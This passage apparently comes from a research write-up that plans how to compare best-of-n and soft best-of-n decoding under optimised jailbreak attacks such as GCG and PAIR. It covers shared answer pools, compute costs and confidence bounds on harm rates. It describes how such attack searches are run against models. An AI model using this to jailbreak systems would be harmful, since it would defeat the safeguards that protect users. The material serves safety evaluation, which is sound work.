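- The researchers report harm per answer and over repeated tries, for each request as well as on average.

The second and third conditions conflict in the simplest design. Given the same sixteen answers, soft best-of-16 has a lower average reward than best-of-16. One solution is to give each decoder 64 answers. Best-of-n can then use only sixteen of them, or pick at random from the top four, as in the repair by Sriraman and Block. Researchers can adjust β until soft best-of-64 reaches the same average reward as best-of-n.

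A shared set of 64 answers also makes the attack cheaper to evaluate. If the answers are ranked by reward, the probability that the answer in position j wins a best-of-16 draw from that set is

C(64 − j, 15) ÷ C(64, 16),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top answer wins with probability 0.25. Adding the probabilities of all the harmful answers estimates how often best-of-16 would fail on that prompt, without drawing a new group of sixteen each time. The exponential weights give the corresponding estimate for soft best-of-64.

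The search would still take a lot of compute. GCG considers 512 candidate prompts at each step, so sampling 64 answers to each would mean generating almost 33,000 per step. A realistic test would have to run the full decoder on only a few candidates per step, or use an attack such as PAIR that tries far fewer prompts. Testing each attack's prompts on the other decoder too would help show whether a difference comes from the decoders or from one search working better.

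Measuring low rates of harm takes many answers as well. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to repeated answers to one prompt. If none of n answers is harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If 100 answers to a prompt are all harmless, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval. At that rate, another 100 tries would produce at least one harmful answer 97.5% of the time, so 100 harmless answers give little reassurance about the next 100. Showing that the rate for one prompt is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 answers, all harmless. Best-of-16 needs 16 draws from the base model for each answer, or about 59,000 in total.

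A literature search found no study that compares weighted sampling with best-of-n under an optimised jailbreak attack. Wachi and colleagues compared the two methods on the same answers, but without an optimised attack. Pathmanathan and Huang ran PAIR against best-of-8 but did not test a weighted sampler. Zhou and Wang adapted their choice of attack to a weighted sampler but did not test best-of-n.
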